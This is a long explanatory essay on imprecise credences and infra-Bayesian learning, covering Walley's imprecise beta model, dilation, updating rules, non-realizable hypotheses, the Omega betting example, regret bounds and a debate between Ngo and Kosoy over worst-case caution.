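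The smooth model doesn't resolve the objection about missing evidence, because its agent needs the same precise weights as an agent that averages. Like the maximin rule, it can also lead an agent to pay to avoid information. In the earlier example, a bet on a fair coin pays $3 on heads and costs $2 on tails, and an informant can say whether the coin "matches" H. With an α of 0.2, the smooth agent would refuse the bet after hearing that they match and accept it after hearing that they don't. If it foresees this and cannot commit to betting regardless, it values the bet at $0.50 without the news and about $0.30 with it. It would therefore pay up to about $0.20 not to be told, compared with $0.50 for the maximin agent.

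### Whether a capable agent would average

An agent with well-supported weights on its priors has good reason to average them. If the manager's experts put the chance of success at 0.1 and 0.8, and long track records give the first expert a 60% chance of being right, the average is 0.38. Averaging uses evidence that the range from 0.1 to 0.8 leaves out, and it ensures that the agent never pays to avoid free information. A smooth agent that can't keep to a plan would gain from making its φ linear for the same reason. But an agent with well-supported weights already had good evidence for them, so its sharp credence isn't a response to pressure on imprecise beliefs.

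Without such evidence, convenience is the only reason I can find to average. Any single prior will keep the agent from turning down both of Elga's bets if the agent consistently acts on it, so the average is no better than 0.3 or 0.7 in this respect. Plan-based choice gives the agent the same protection without averaging.

Averaging is most convenient for a system that runs as many copies, but the copies must average with the same weights. If one copy spreads its weight evenly over the range of odds in favor of H and another spreads it evenly over the range of odds against, the first will refuse bet A and the second will refuse bet B. Together they turn down a certain $5, even though each has averaged the same credal set into a sharp credence.

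## Drawing from an urn of unknown composition

An agent that has no evidence for how to weight the priors in its credal set has little reason to average them into one. But evidence can also narrow the set directly. If it always did, capable agents would end up with nearly sharp credences wherever they had plenty of data, even if nobody exploited them, competed with them or trained them.

The standard test case is an urn that holds red and white balls in an unknown proportion. The agent draws a ball, notes its color, puts it back and draws again.

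### Walley's imprecise beta model

Walley's model uses beta priors, a common family of distributions over the proportion of red balls. Each has a starting credence t that the next ball is red, and a strength s, which works like a number of draws the agent has already seen. After k reds in n real draws, the credence that the next ball is red is:

(k + st) / (n + s)

The imprecise beta model fixes s and includes a prior for every t between 0 and 1. With s = 2, the agent's range after k reds in n draws is:

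Lowest credence: k / (n + 2)

Highest credence: (k + 2) / (n + 2)

Width: 2 / (n + 2)

The width falls from 1 before any draws to 0.2 after 8 draws and 0.02 after 98. Let H in Elga's two bets be the claim that the next ball is red. A maximin agent that judges each bet separately refuses both only if its range for H stretches from 0.4 or below to 0.6 or above. From the ninth draw on, the range is too narrow for that, so the agent accepts at least one bet.

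Bernard (2006) explains in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* that s is the number of draws it takes to halve the imprecision. If s is close to 0, the agent learns too fast, and a single red ball makes it almost certain that every ball is red. If s is very large, it hardly learns at all. Bernard suggests a value of 1 or 2. The choice is somewhat arbitrary, as Carr would point out, but it matters less as the draws accumulate. After 98 draws, the width is about 0.01 with s = 1 and 0.02 with s = 2.

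A problem with a uniform prior, which spreads its weight evenly over all proportions, is that the resulting credences depend on how the agent categorizes the outcomes. *Inferences from Multinomial Data* (Walley 1996) considers a bag of marbles whose possible colors are unknown. Suppose the first six are blue, green, blue, blue, green and red. With a uniform prior, the credence that the next is red is 1/4 if the agent uses the categories "red" and "other", 2/9 if it uses red, blue and green, and 1/5 if it adds a category for any other color. The many-color version of Walley's model, with s = 2, gives the same range, 1/8 to 3/8, in all three cases.

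### When opinions merge

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general result about the merging of opinions. Suppose two agents with sharp credences, P and Q, see the same data and agree in advance about which events have probability zero. Then, with probability 1 according to both agents:

the largest difference between P(A | first n draws) and Q(A | first n draws), over all future events A, tends to 0 as n grows

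The theorem doesn't require independent draws. But it compares two priors at a time, and a credal set narrows only if all its members converge together.

In 2002, Massimo Marinacci gave conditions under which an agent's ambiguity about an urn's composition fades as it draws from the urn. *Learning from ambiguous and misspecified models* (Marinacci and Massari, 2019) restates and extends this result. The agent draws with replacement from one urn with finitely many possible compositions. Its set of priors is compact (closed and bounded), and every prior gives the true composition a positive probability. Under these conditions, with probability 1, all the priors concentrate on the true composition as the agent updates them on more draws.

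In one example, an urn holds three balls, either one or two of them white. The agent has two priors, one giving "two white" a probability of 1/2 and the other 3/4, so its credence that the first ball is white ranges from 0.50 to 0.58. Each white draw doubles the odds on "two white" and each red draw halves them. Once the white draws outnumber the red by five, the credence that the next ball is white ranges only from about 0.657 to 0.663.

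*When does ambiguity fade away?* (Massari and Newton, 2020) extends the result to urns that could hold any proportion of red. For a compact set of beta priors, the range of credences narrows whenever the observed frequency of red stays away from 0 and 1, even if that frequency never converges. So an agent can have nearly sharp credences while its best estimate is still changing. When the range is narrow, the priors in the set yield similar credences, but these may all be wrong, as can happen when none of a learner's hypotheses is true.

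### Sets that never narrow

Compactness matters because without it a credal set can include priors that respond arbitrarily slowly to evidence. Suppose the set contains every beta prior. The credences of any two members eventually converge, as Blackwell and Dubins's theorem implies. But after 98 reds in 98 draws, a member with a strength of one million and a starting credence of 0.01 still gives red a probability of only about 0.01. However many draws the agent makes, the set contains stronger priors that have barely moved, so the agent's credence in red still ranges from 0 to 1. Philosophers call this problem inertia.

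According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Walley was unmoved by it. He thought complete ignorance was a rather trivial state and nobody should expect useful conclusions from it, but that priors close to complete ignorance could still lead to reasonable conclusions. Rinard argues that complete ignorance is never a legitimate state of belief.

Ruling it out has a drawback, however. Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* that an agent with a less extreme set of beta priors is certain, before drawing anything, that an endless series of draws will include at least one red ball. That is a strong opinion to hold without evidence, and avoiding such opinions was a large part of the case for imprecise credences. An agent that updates in the standard way must hold some opinions of this kind to learn from the urn.

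Even with Walley's set, an agent can stop learning if it sometimes misreads colors. The set includes priors with t as close to 0 as we like, and an agent with such a prior is almost sure that the urn has no red balls. One red ball would prove it wrong if it never misread colors, but if it misreads one in a thousand, it can attribute every apparent red to a misreading. The lowest credence in the set therefore stays at 0 and, by the same reasoning, the highest stays at 1. Limiting t to values between 0.01 and 0.99 makes the set compact, which lets the agent learn again.

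### A new urn for every draw

Inertia comes from the agent's priors, but ambiguity can also persist because of how the world produces the data. In *Learning Under Ambiguity*, Epstein and Schneider (2007) study agents that are unsure how to interpret the signals they receive. They find that ambiguity may then persist however many signals arrive, and that an agent's confidence can fall as well as rise.

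For example, suppose an urn holds ten balls. Seven stay in the urn, but before each draw somebody replaces the other three with balls of unknown color. At best, the agent will learn the colors of the seven permanent balls. If three of those are red, the chance that the next ball is red could be anything from 0.3, if none of the new balls are red, to 0.6, if all of them are. If the agent can't learn anything about the next replacements from earlier ones, its range will still be 0.3 to 0.6 after a million draws.

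An agent that wrongly assumes it is always drawing from the same urn will narrow its range anyway, because the width in Walley's model depends only on the number of draws. Suppose the replacement balls are red for the first 98 draws and 59 of those draws come up red. With s = 2, the agent's range is 0.59 to 0.61. If the replacements are then white, it will pay $0.55 for a ticket on red that is worth $0.30 on average. A sharp agent with a uniform prior has a credence of 0.60 and makes the same mistake. Whoever chooses the replacement balls can exploit both agents, but not an agent that has kept the wider range.

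Marinacci and Massari are also wary of assuming that ambiguity usually fades in practice. For stock market returns, for example, they see no definite statistical test that favors one forecasting model over its rivals, despite the large amount of data.

### News that widens the range

Evidence can even make a sharp credence imprecise. This happened in the example from Elga's correction, where an informant says whether a fair coin matches an unrelated claim. Let X be the claim that the coin has landed heads, and let Y be the unrelated claim, in which the agent's credence now runs from 0.1 to 0.9. For a member of the credal set that gives Y a probability of y:

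P(X | match) = 0.5y / (0.5y + 0.5(1 − y)) = y

P(X | no match) = 0.5(1 − y) / (0.5(1 − y) + 0.5y) = 1 − y

Whichever answer the agent hears, its credence in X therefore widens from exactly 0.5 to the range from 0.1 to 0.9, an effect called dilation.

The philosopher Roger White considers dilation a sign that something is wrong with imprecise credences. He argues that if an agent knows its credence in X will run from 0.1 to 0.9 whatever it hears, it should already have that credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the two answers leave the agent in different states, even though the range for X is the same. After "match", every member gives X and Y the same probability, and after "no match", the probabilities it gives them add up to 1. Each member's present credence in X is also the average of its possible future ones. If it gives Y probability y, its credence in X will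 become either y or 1 − y, and these average to its present 0.5.

A group of people with sharp credences would behave the same way. They could all agree that X has a probability of 0.5 but disagree about Y. Once they heard the news, they would disagree about X too, though none of them would have reasoned badly. The news is irrelevant to X only for someone whose credence in Y is exactly 0.5, so White's objection doesn't show that the agent should ignore the news.

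Dilation is the reason a maximin agent may pay to avoid information. Before the news, a bet that wins $11 if X is true and loses $10 if X is false is worth $0.50 under every member of the set. After either answer, its lower expectation is:

0.1 × 11 − 0.9 × 10 = −7.90

The agent would then refuse the bet, so it will pay up to $0.50 to stay ignorant. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent with sharp credences never has a reason to pay to avoid free information, because such information can't lower the expected value of the agent's best choice.

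The table shows what the agent can expect from each plan if it will hear the news before deciding on the bet.

| Plan | If Y has probability 0.1 | If 0.5 | If 0.9 | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet whatever the answer | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Bet only if they match | −$3.95 | $0.25 | $4.45 | −$3.95 |
| Bet only if they don't match | $4.45 | $0.25 | −$3.95 | −$3.95 |
| Never bet | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

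A sharp agent using any one probability function from the credal set would not pay to avoid the news. If it gave Y a probability of 0.9, it would value the news at $3.95, because it could then bet only after a match. The maximin agent pays to avoid the news because it expects its later self to judge the bet by a different worst case after each answer.

Plan-based choice removes the problem, because the agent can commit in advance to bet whatever the answer turns out to be. The widening also need not last. If the agent later learns whether Y is true, it can work out whether X is true.

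### Rules that discard priors

An agent could also escape inertia by changing how it updates. Standard updating drops only the members that assigned the evidence zero probability. Peden and colleagues compare it with two alternatives.

Alpha Cut also drops members that predicted the evidence poorly, meaning those that gave it less than α times the highest probability any member gave it, where α is between 0 and 1. Calibration, which draws on work by Henry Kyburg and Jon Williamson, calculates the range from the observed frequencies. In simple coin-tossing problems, it uses a confidence interval, which excludes any chance of heads that would make the observed tosses too surprising.

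The table shows how an agent that starts with the full range from 0 to 1 responds to a coin that always lands heads. Peden and colleagues set α at 0.75 and give Calibration a significance level of 0.5, which makes its intervals unusually narrow.

| Rule | After 1 head | After 292 heads | What it sacrifices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard updating | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | Learning from complete ignorance |
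| Alpha Cut | 0.75 to 1 | 0.75 to 1 | Caution about small samples; protection from sure losses |
| Calibration | 0.25 to 1 | 0.995 to 1 | Protection from sure losses over a series of choices |

Alpha Cut lets the agent learn, but the agent rules out a fair coin after one head and then learns nothing from the next 291 heads. Alpha Cut can also lead to an immediate sure loss. In another example, the agent starts with a range from 0.01 to 0.99 and sees three heads and one tail. Its credence then runs from about 0.74 to 0.98 for heads and from about 0.72 to 0.96 for tails. It will pay $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 on heads and another $0.60 for one that pays $1 on tails, so it spends $1.20 to get back $1.

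Some of these faults come from how Peden and colleagues apply the rule. Their agent makes one cut for heads and another for tails, always setting the lowest credence in an outcome at 0.75 times the highest. If it made a single cut, based on the probability each member had given to the whole series of tosses, it would keep one credal set, and Walley's result would protect it from an immediate sure loss. It would also keep learning, because 200 heads in a row would rule out any fixed chance of heads below about 0.9986, but it would still rule out a fair coin after one toss.

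A single cut would not prevent losses over time either. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and then lights a lamp. If the coin landed tails, a second fair coin decides whether the lamp is green or red. If it landed heads, the color depends on a mechanism about which the agent knows nothing. Let w be the probability that the mechanism picks green. Then:

P(green) = 0.25 + 0.5w

P(heads | green) = 0.5w / (0.25 + 0.5w)

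The highest probability any member gave green is 0.75, so with α at 0.75 the agent drops every member that gave green a probability below 0.5625. The remaining members have a w of at least 0.625, and the agent's credence in heads runs from about 0.56 to 0.67. By symmetry, the range is the same if the lamp is red. An agent that judges each trade separately will therefore sell a $1 ticket on heads for $0.51 before it sees the lamp and buy one back for $0.55 afterward, losing four cents whatever happens. Under standard updating, its credence in heads would run from 0 to 0.67, and it would refuse to buy.

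An agent that uses calibration doesn't rule out a fair coin after one toss, and it learns quickly from long runs. But calibration too can lead to a sure loss over a series of choices, unless the agent takes its earlier choices into account. Standard updating can avoid such losses with some decision rules but not others.

Discarding priors doesn't always sharpen credences. *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and non-vanishing ambiguity* models an agent that updates only the priors that pass a plausibility test against the data. The agent's ambiguity can persist even when every draw comes from the same urn. The model is meant to explain experiments in which people kept violating the sure-thing principle.

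### What the remaining imprecision costs

Peden and colleagues also test the rules in a betting game. In each of 1,000 rounds, a player sees four new tosses of a coin with a fixed bias, then bets on heads at a random price between 0 and 1, bets on tails, or abstains. A sharp player with a uniform prior did at least as well as any other. A player using Calibration matched it when its decision rule gave an act's best expected value three times the weight of its worst. With the same decision rule, players using standard updating or Alpha Cut fell behind when the coin was heavily biased.

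That result depends on the starting set. The players using standard updating and Alpha Cut began with beta priors of strength 100, so early tosses barely moved the most extreme members. After eight heads in nine tosses, the range under standard updating was still 0.08 to 0.98. With Walley's s = 2, it would have been 0.73 to 0.91, and even a maximin agent would have bought a ticket on heads at $0.70. Peden and colleagues accept that a player with a narrower starting set would earn more, but they think such a set represents the player's initial ignorance less faithfully.

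We can estimate what Walley's set would cost a maximin agent in this game. The sharp player's uniform prior is the middle member of the set with s = 2, so its credence is always the midpoint of the agent's range. The two make the same bets unless the price falls inside that range, in which case the maximin agent abstains. The sharp player expects to earn an average of 1/(n + 2)² dollars a round from its extra bets, where n is the number of tosses seen so far. Over all 1,000 rounds, this adds up to about five cents of the at least $250 it expects to earn in total.

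The cost persists when somebody keeps replacing three of the ten balls. The maximin agent's range stays at 0.3 to 0.6, and a sharp agent with a credence of 0.45 expects to earn 2.25 cents more per draw, or $22.50 over 1,000 draws. Whether it earns that much depends on who chooses the replacement balls.

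## A learner whose hypotheses leave out the real world

An agent that keeps drawing from an urn of fixed composition ends up with nearly sharp credences, because every prior in its set gives the true composition some probability. Learning theorists call such a problem realizable. In a non-realizable problem, none of the hypotheses the agent can represent is true, and more data may make its credences sharper without making them accurate.

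A prior has a "grain of truth" if it gives the true hypothesis a nonzero probability. Gelb (2025) argues in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* that an agent in the physical world can't count on its prior having a grain of truth. No learner can consider every possible environment, so it must start from a limited class of hypotheses, and an exact description of the physical world is far too complex to be in that class.

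### Why an agent cannot contain its world

The world is also more complex than the agent because it includes the agent. An exact model of the world would have to reproduce all of the agent's computation and everything else, which is more than the agent can run. Gelb calls this problem irreflexivity.

The same problem arises between two agents. Suppose Alice and Bob each choose a move by first simulating the other's reasoning, step by step, to the end. Alice's simulation takes at least as long as Bob's reasoning, and she needs extra time to act on the result, so she must take longer than Bob. By the same argument, Bob must take longer than Alice. Both can't be true, so at least one of them has to approximate the other's reasoning, even if both get faster computers.

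*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes a version of this problem for learners. Alice and Bob play a game, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class H. But a strategy that learns to do well against everything in H may not belong to H. If Bob uses one outside H, Alice's assumption about him is false. Finding a broad and natural class that contains its own learners is still an open problem.

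One reader of Gelb's essay objected that learning doesn't always require simulation. Suppose a learner knows that a function takes a network of points and returns either the size of the largest group in which all the points are connected to each other, or the size of the largest group in which none are. Both are very hard to compute for large networks, but the learner can find out which one it faces by testing the function on ten points that are all connected to each other, since the first would return 10 and the second would return 1. The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that nobody is likely to find a class of hypotheses that people can write down, that a machine can learn, and that includes an exact description of the universe. The example does show that an agent can identify a true hypothesis it can't compute, but only if that hypothesis was among the ones it started with.

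### Heads and tails in doubling blocks

A learner with the wrong hypotheses may still do well. Take one that assumes a coin has a fixed chance of heads and starts with a uniform prior over that chance. After k heads in n tosses, its credence in heads on the next toss follows Laplace's rule of succession:

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

If the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, this credence settles near 1/2. The learner misses the pattern, but 1/2 is the best approximation its hypotheses allow.

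Gelb's second example is worse. The coin lands heads once, then tails twice, then heads four times, and so on, with each block twice as long as the one before.

| Block just ended | Tosses so far | Heads so far | Credence in heads | Next block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 heads | 7 | 5 | 0.67 | 8 tails |
| 8 tails | 15 | 5 | 0.35 | 16 heads |
| 16 heads | 31 | 21 | 0.67 | 32 tails |
| 32 tails | 63 | 21 | 0.34 | 64 heads |
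| 1,024 heads | 2,047 | 1,365 | 0.67 | 2,048 tails |

At the end of each block, the learner gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that is about to stop coming up, and it takes longer to correct itself each time. At the start of the last block in the table, someone who knows the pattern can begin selling it tickets for $0.60 that pay $1 on heads. The learner will buy 228 worthless tickets in a row, paying $136.80, before its credence in heads falls below 0.6.

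A credal set doesn't help if all its members share the false assumption, as with the urn whose balls somebody kept replacing. A maximin agent with Walley's set would buy the same tickets. A better sharp prior would help. Only nine of the first 1,023 tosses differ from the toss before, so a learner that tracks how often a toss matches the previous one would predict this sequence very well. But any learner that follows a fixed procedure would do badly on the sequence in which each toss lands on whichever side that learner thinks less likely. Producing that sequence takes slightly more computation than the learner uses.

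Vanessa Kosoy, the mathematician whose research program produced infra-Bayesianism, sees this as a general fault of sharp priors. In an interview that Gelb quotes, Kosoy says that Bayesian agents have a "dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". All their hypotheses are simple enough for them to compute, so they wrongly give probability 1 to the world being that simple.

### Bob, Ingrid and Omega

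Gelb shows how a more powerful agent, Omega, could exploit this. Omega has two independent yes-no questions, each equally likely to have the answer yes or no. It picks one and offers the other player a bet on it. The other player may answer yes or no, or refuse the bet. A right answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Omega can predict both the true answers and what the other player would say.

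Bob has sharp credences and sees a bet that is slightly in his favor:

½ × 1.10 − ½ × 1 = 0.05

But his answers to both questions are right only a quarter of the time. In all other cases, there is at least one question that he would get wrong, and Omega asks it. His true expected payoff is:

¼ × 1.10 − ¾ × 1 = −0.475

Bob wins one round in four, so this is a loss on average rather than the sure loss Gelb describes. Repetition makes an overall loss nearly certain. Over 100 rounds he loses $47.50 on average, and luck would rarely change that by more than about $18.

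Bob accepts because he assumes that his answers don't influence the facts. Whatever single probability function he has over the true answers and Omega's choice, once he hears the question, he must give either "yes" or "no" a probability of at least 1/2. So there is always an answer that he expects to earn him at least five cents.

Ingrid, the other player in Gelb's story, has a credal set that contains every probability function Bob might have had. If she plans to say yes to both questions, then under one member of the set, Omega asks a question whose answer is no whenever at least one of the two has that answer. Her expected payoff under that member is −$0.475. For any other pair of answers, there is likewise a member under which Omega asks a question she would get wrong whenever there is one, so by the maximin rule she refuses and gets nothing.

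Refusing is Ingrid's best choice only if Omega can foresee everything she does. If she could answer by tossing a coin that Omega can't predict, she would be right half the time whichever question came up, and her lower expectation would rise to five cents.

### Could a sharp agent model Omega?

The obvious reply is that Bob should have considered why Omega was offering the bet. Gelb answers that Bob could refuse only by dropping his assumption about causes and accepting an odd causal structure. But the structure needn't be odd, because Omega chooses the question after predicting Bob's answers. How Bob would answer therefore affects which question he gets, but not which answer is true.

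A sharp agent that compares whole plans can take this into account. If Bob gives a probability of a to Omega's choosing the question in this hostile way, and otherwise thinks the choice is random, the plan of betting is worth:

0.05(1 − a) − 0.475a

This is negative if a is more than about 9.5%. A moderately suspicious sharp agent therefore refuses, as Ingrid does, and needs only a rough model of Omega to do so. A single round of the bet doesn't show that an agent needs imprecise credences.

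The problem is harder when the rounds repeat. Suppose Bob considers two hypotheses equally likely: either Omega always chooses at random, so that he wins half the time, or Omega is always hostile, so that he wins a quarter of the time. Omega chooses at random for 1,000 rounds, and Bob makes about $50. Then Omega turns hostile. By then Bob has such strong evidence for a fair Omega that he keeps betting for about 1,080 more rounds and loses about $510. He is in the same position as the learner facing doubling blocks.

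Bob would react much sooner if his prior allowed for a change in Omega's behavior. But if Omega can run Bob's whole reasoning and Bob can't run Omega's, Omega can search for whatever behavior Bob's prior handles worst.

### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

Infra-Bayesianism lets a hypothesis leave parts of the world unspecified. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis gives each action a credal set of probability distributions over outcomes, where a Bayesian hypothesis gives it a single distribution. The hypothesis is true if the real distribution falls somewhere in that set on every round. Within the set, the world may behave in any way, including in response to the agent's past actions.

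*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates this with a city that sets its traffic lights each day. One road leads from a residential area to the beach and another to the cinema. The average number of leisure trips is constant but unknown, and the split between beach and cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights themselves. A hypothesis specifies the average and leaves the split open. The city can learn the average from experience while preparing for the worst split.

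The agent wants to do as well as it could if it knew the true hypothesis h* but still had to prepare for the worst within it. In the notation of credal sets:

V(h) = the maximum over actions x of the minimum over p in h(x) of Eₚ(reward)

Regret after T rounds = T × V(h*) − expected total reward

A learner succeeds if its regret grows more slowly than T, because its average reward then approaches the guaranteed value or exceeds it.

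We can apply this to Omega with two hypotheses. The first is that whoever bets has at least a 1/2 chance of winning every round, which guarantees five cents a round on average. The second is that anything may happen, which guarantees only the zero that comes from refusing to bet. Suppose a learner bets until it is $60 down and then refuses for good. It can't lose more than $61, whatever Omega does. If Omega chooses fairly, the chance that the learner ever reaches its limit is less than 1 in 200, so it almost always keeps betting and earning its average of five cents a round. It doesn't need to assign probabilities to the ways Omega might behave.

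This also shows why a mixture of the set is no substitute for the set itself. A weighted average of Ingrid's credal set is a single probability function like Bob's, and every such function makes some answer worth giving, so an agent that averaged her set would bet. Kosoy's complaint about dogmatism applies to mixtures in general. If an agent can compute the weights and the members, it can also compute the average, so it is again certain that the world is no more complex than itself. A credal set can include distributions that the agent could never compute, because a condition such as "at least a 1/2 chance on every round" covers them without listing them.

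The least favorable prior justified the maximin agent's choices in simpler problems, but it can't be used to defend averaging here. Omega sees through any attempt to randomize, so no member of Ingrid's set makes refusing the best option.

### Updating without forgetting the plan

Updating a credal set member by member gave the maximin agent a reason to pay to avoid news. Infra-Bayesianism uses a different rule, which Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, explain and implement. When an observation rules out some possibilities, the agent doesn't discard what its plan would have earned in them. It adds that amount to each member's value. After learning D, it ranks its options by the lowest value, over all p in C, of:

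p(D) × Eₚ(payoff | D) + p(not D) × Eₚ(payoff | not D)

The agent can no longer change the second term, but the term differs between members, so it affects which of them is the worst case. (The full rule also rescales the result, which leaves the ranking unchanged.)

Take the earlier bet that wins $11 if a fair coin landed heads and loses $10 if it landed tails. The agent's credence in the unrelated claim Y runs from 0.1 to 0.9, and its plan is to bet whatever it hears. It now learns that the coin "matches" Y. For a member that gives Y a probability of y:

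Bet: 0.5(21y − 10) + 0.5(11 − 21y) = 0.50

Refuse: 0 + 0.5(11 − 21y), which is −3.95 at y = 0.9

The agent therefore bets and has no reason to pay for silence, because the rule builds plan-based choice into learning.

### What these learners can guarantee

Kosoy's thesis studies bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions and sees only the outcome of the one it chose. The proposed algorithm starts with a class of hypotheses and picks the one that would guarantee the highest reward if true. It repeats the best action under that hypothesis until the average outcome is precise enough to narrow the class substantially, discards the hypotheses that don't fit, and picks again. This optimism is useful because the agent either gets the reward it expected or falls short and learns something.

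Kosoy proves that the regret of this algorithm grows roughly in proportion to √T, under four assumptions:

- Each credal set restricts only the average outcome.
- The restrictions are linear equations, not inequalities.
- The reward is a convex function of the outcome and doesn't change too steeply.
- A fixed number of parameters, entering linearly, describes the whole class of hypotheses.

If the hypotheses are also far enough apart, regret grows only with the logarithm of T.

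The second assumption excludes many hypotheses. It allows "the average number of leisure trips is 4,000", which is an equation, but not "the chance of a reward is between 0.3 and 0.6", which is a pair of inequalities. For one family of inequality hypotheses, Kosoy shows that any learner's regret grows at least as fast as T to the power (D − 3)/(D − 1), where D is the number of dimensions. The exponent is 1/3 for four dimensions and 0.9 for 21, so the agent would learn very slowly in a complex problem. The learner with the $60 limit avoids this only because it considers just two hypotheses.

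*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends the theory to hypotheses with any convex sets and develops a measure of how hard each class of hypotheses is to learn. Its algorithm estimates outcomes by running an imaginary betting market in which each hypothesis has its own bettor. An extra, pessimistic bettor profits whenever the market expects too much reward. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. The predictions therefore can't keep erring in a way that a true hypothesis could detect, because that hypothesis's bettor would eventually own more than the total wealth.

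Appel and Kosoy apply this to reinforcement learning over repeated episodes, with a finite number of states and actions, where an adversary picks each transition from a credal set. Over T episodes, their algorithm's regret grows as √T, compared with T^(2/3) for the best earlier result. Leaving aside constants, the average regret per episode after a million episodes would be about 1/1,000 instead of 1/100. But the algorithm is not computationally efficient, which is a serious problem for a theory about agents with limited computing power.

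For one special case, Kosoy and Pathak found a learner that achieves √T regret in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The available actions and the possible outcomes must each form a ball, the reward must be linear, and the hypotheses must be linear equations whose solution sets cut through the outcome ball by some margin rather than just touching its edge. The two also show that several small generalizations are NP-hard, so an efficient method for any of them would give efficient solutions to a large family of problems that most computer scientists consider intractable.

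All these results measure regret against the guaranteed value, which can be far below what a better-informed agent would earn. The usual standard is the best fixed course of action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy chose the guaranteed value instead partly because, for some problems in their setting, regret against the usual standard grows exponentially with episode length.

### Experiments against sharp learners

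Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner, for small problems in which the agent's actions don't change its future options. As a check, they gave it a single probability distribution, and its choices matched those of an ordinary Bayesian agent exactly.

In Aryal and colleagues' first test of worst-case behavior, the first arm has between a 0.3 and 0.7 chance of giving a reward, and the second has between a 0.4 and 0.8 chance. An unknown process resets both chances at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks the second arm, which guarantees at least a 0.4 chance of a reward. The Bayesian agents it beats are each certain of one extreme combination, such as 0.7 for the first arm and 0.4 for the second, and some of them pick the first arm. Aryal and colleagues concede that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed range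 would also have picked the second arm.

The trap experiment is more informative. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The reported figures fit a 1% chance per pull and runs of 100 pulls. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to the world being risky, and chooses the arm with the best worst case across safe and risky worlds. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that maximize expected reward at each step. Regret here is measured against an agent that knows everything about the world.

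| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

Bayesian agents did much the same when they used Thompson sampling, which means drawing a hypothesis at random from one's current beliefs and acting on it. Their median regret in mostly risky worlds was 28.8 with the accurate prior and 595.2 with the inaccurate one.

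The infra-Bayesian agent did no better than a Bayesian with an accurate prior, and far better than one whose prior was badly wrong. But a Bayesian doesn't need an accurate prior to avoid the trap. Once it knows which arm gives more reward, that arm has an expected value of 0.7 − 10r, where r is its credence that the world is risky, and the other arm has an expected value of 0.3. So it avoids the trap if r is above 4%. The Bayesian that failed had a credence of 1% that the world was risky, when it was risky 99% of the time. A credence of 5% would have made it cautious.

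In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent lost nearly all of the 40 points at stake between the two arms by being cautious. A Bayesian agent loses less on average, even with rare disasters. If 1% of worlds are risky and it loses the full 960 points in every one of them, its average regret rises by only 9.6. A developer who selected agents by average reward in such worlds would choose the Bayesian.

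### Does preparing for the worst cost too much?

Richard Ngo, an AI alignment researcher, raised this objection to infra-Bayesianism in 2026. He accepts that agents face Knightian uncertainty, which nobody can sensibly put a number on, but he thinks treating everything uncertain in this way as an adversary would have severe drawbacks.

Kosoy called the objection confused. On Kosoy's account, an infra-Bayesian learner tries its more optimistic hypotheses first, so the region it treats as adversarial shrinks until the learner can't reduce it any further. If the remaining region weren't adversarial, some simple policy could exploit it. That policy would depend on some regularity, which the learner could adopt as a further hypothesis. So the learner is arguably right to treat the remaining region as an adversary.

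The example of the learner with the $60 limit supports Kosoy's view. Ingrid, whose only hypothesis is that anything may happen, always refuses an honest Omega's offers and forgoes $50 over 1,000 rounds. If she adds the hypothesis that she will win at least half the time, and tries it first, she collects nearly all of that $50 and risks a limited sum. Appel and Kosoy state the general result that a learner with low regret on every hypothesis in its class earns, on average, at least about as much as the most generous true hypothesis guarantees.

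This reply is weaker in the trap experiment. The agent there never learned that it was in a safe world, because it chose by its worst case and so avoided the arm that would have revealed this. An optimistic learner would have pulled that arm. But in a risky world, an agent can discover the trap only by falling into it, and 100 pulls would fail to trigger it 37% of the time. Learning can shrink the uncertain region with little loss only if mistakes are small compared with what the agent could gain over its lifetime. The regret bounds reflect this, since they grow with the range of possible rewards. With rewards from −1,000 to 1 and only 100 rounds, a √T bound is too loose to be useful.

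Ngo's discussion also led to a dispute over whether any of this matters for superintelligence. Another researcher argued that much of what looks like a failure of Bayesian theory reflects limited thinking power. A person with limited abilities might predict their life better by consulting Tarot cards, but a superintelligence would not need them. On this view, the arguments for sharp credences apply best to capable agents with small, finite problems, and humans are more like a superintelligence when their problems are small.

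Ngo replied that a superintelligence is limited too, and that one can't easily rule out that it would find a use for "12-dimensional planet-sized Tarot cards". The other researcher distinguished having limits, which a clean theory can handle, from needing rules of thumb that stop being useful above some level of intelligence. Ngo asked what happens when many agents gain computing power together, since other agents are the most interesting part of most environments. The researcher answered that theories of idealized reasoners with growing computing power already cover this case, and that such a reasoner's probabilities can stay well calibrated even among agents with more computing power.

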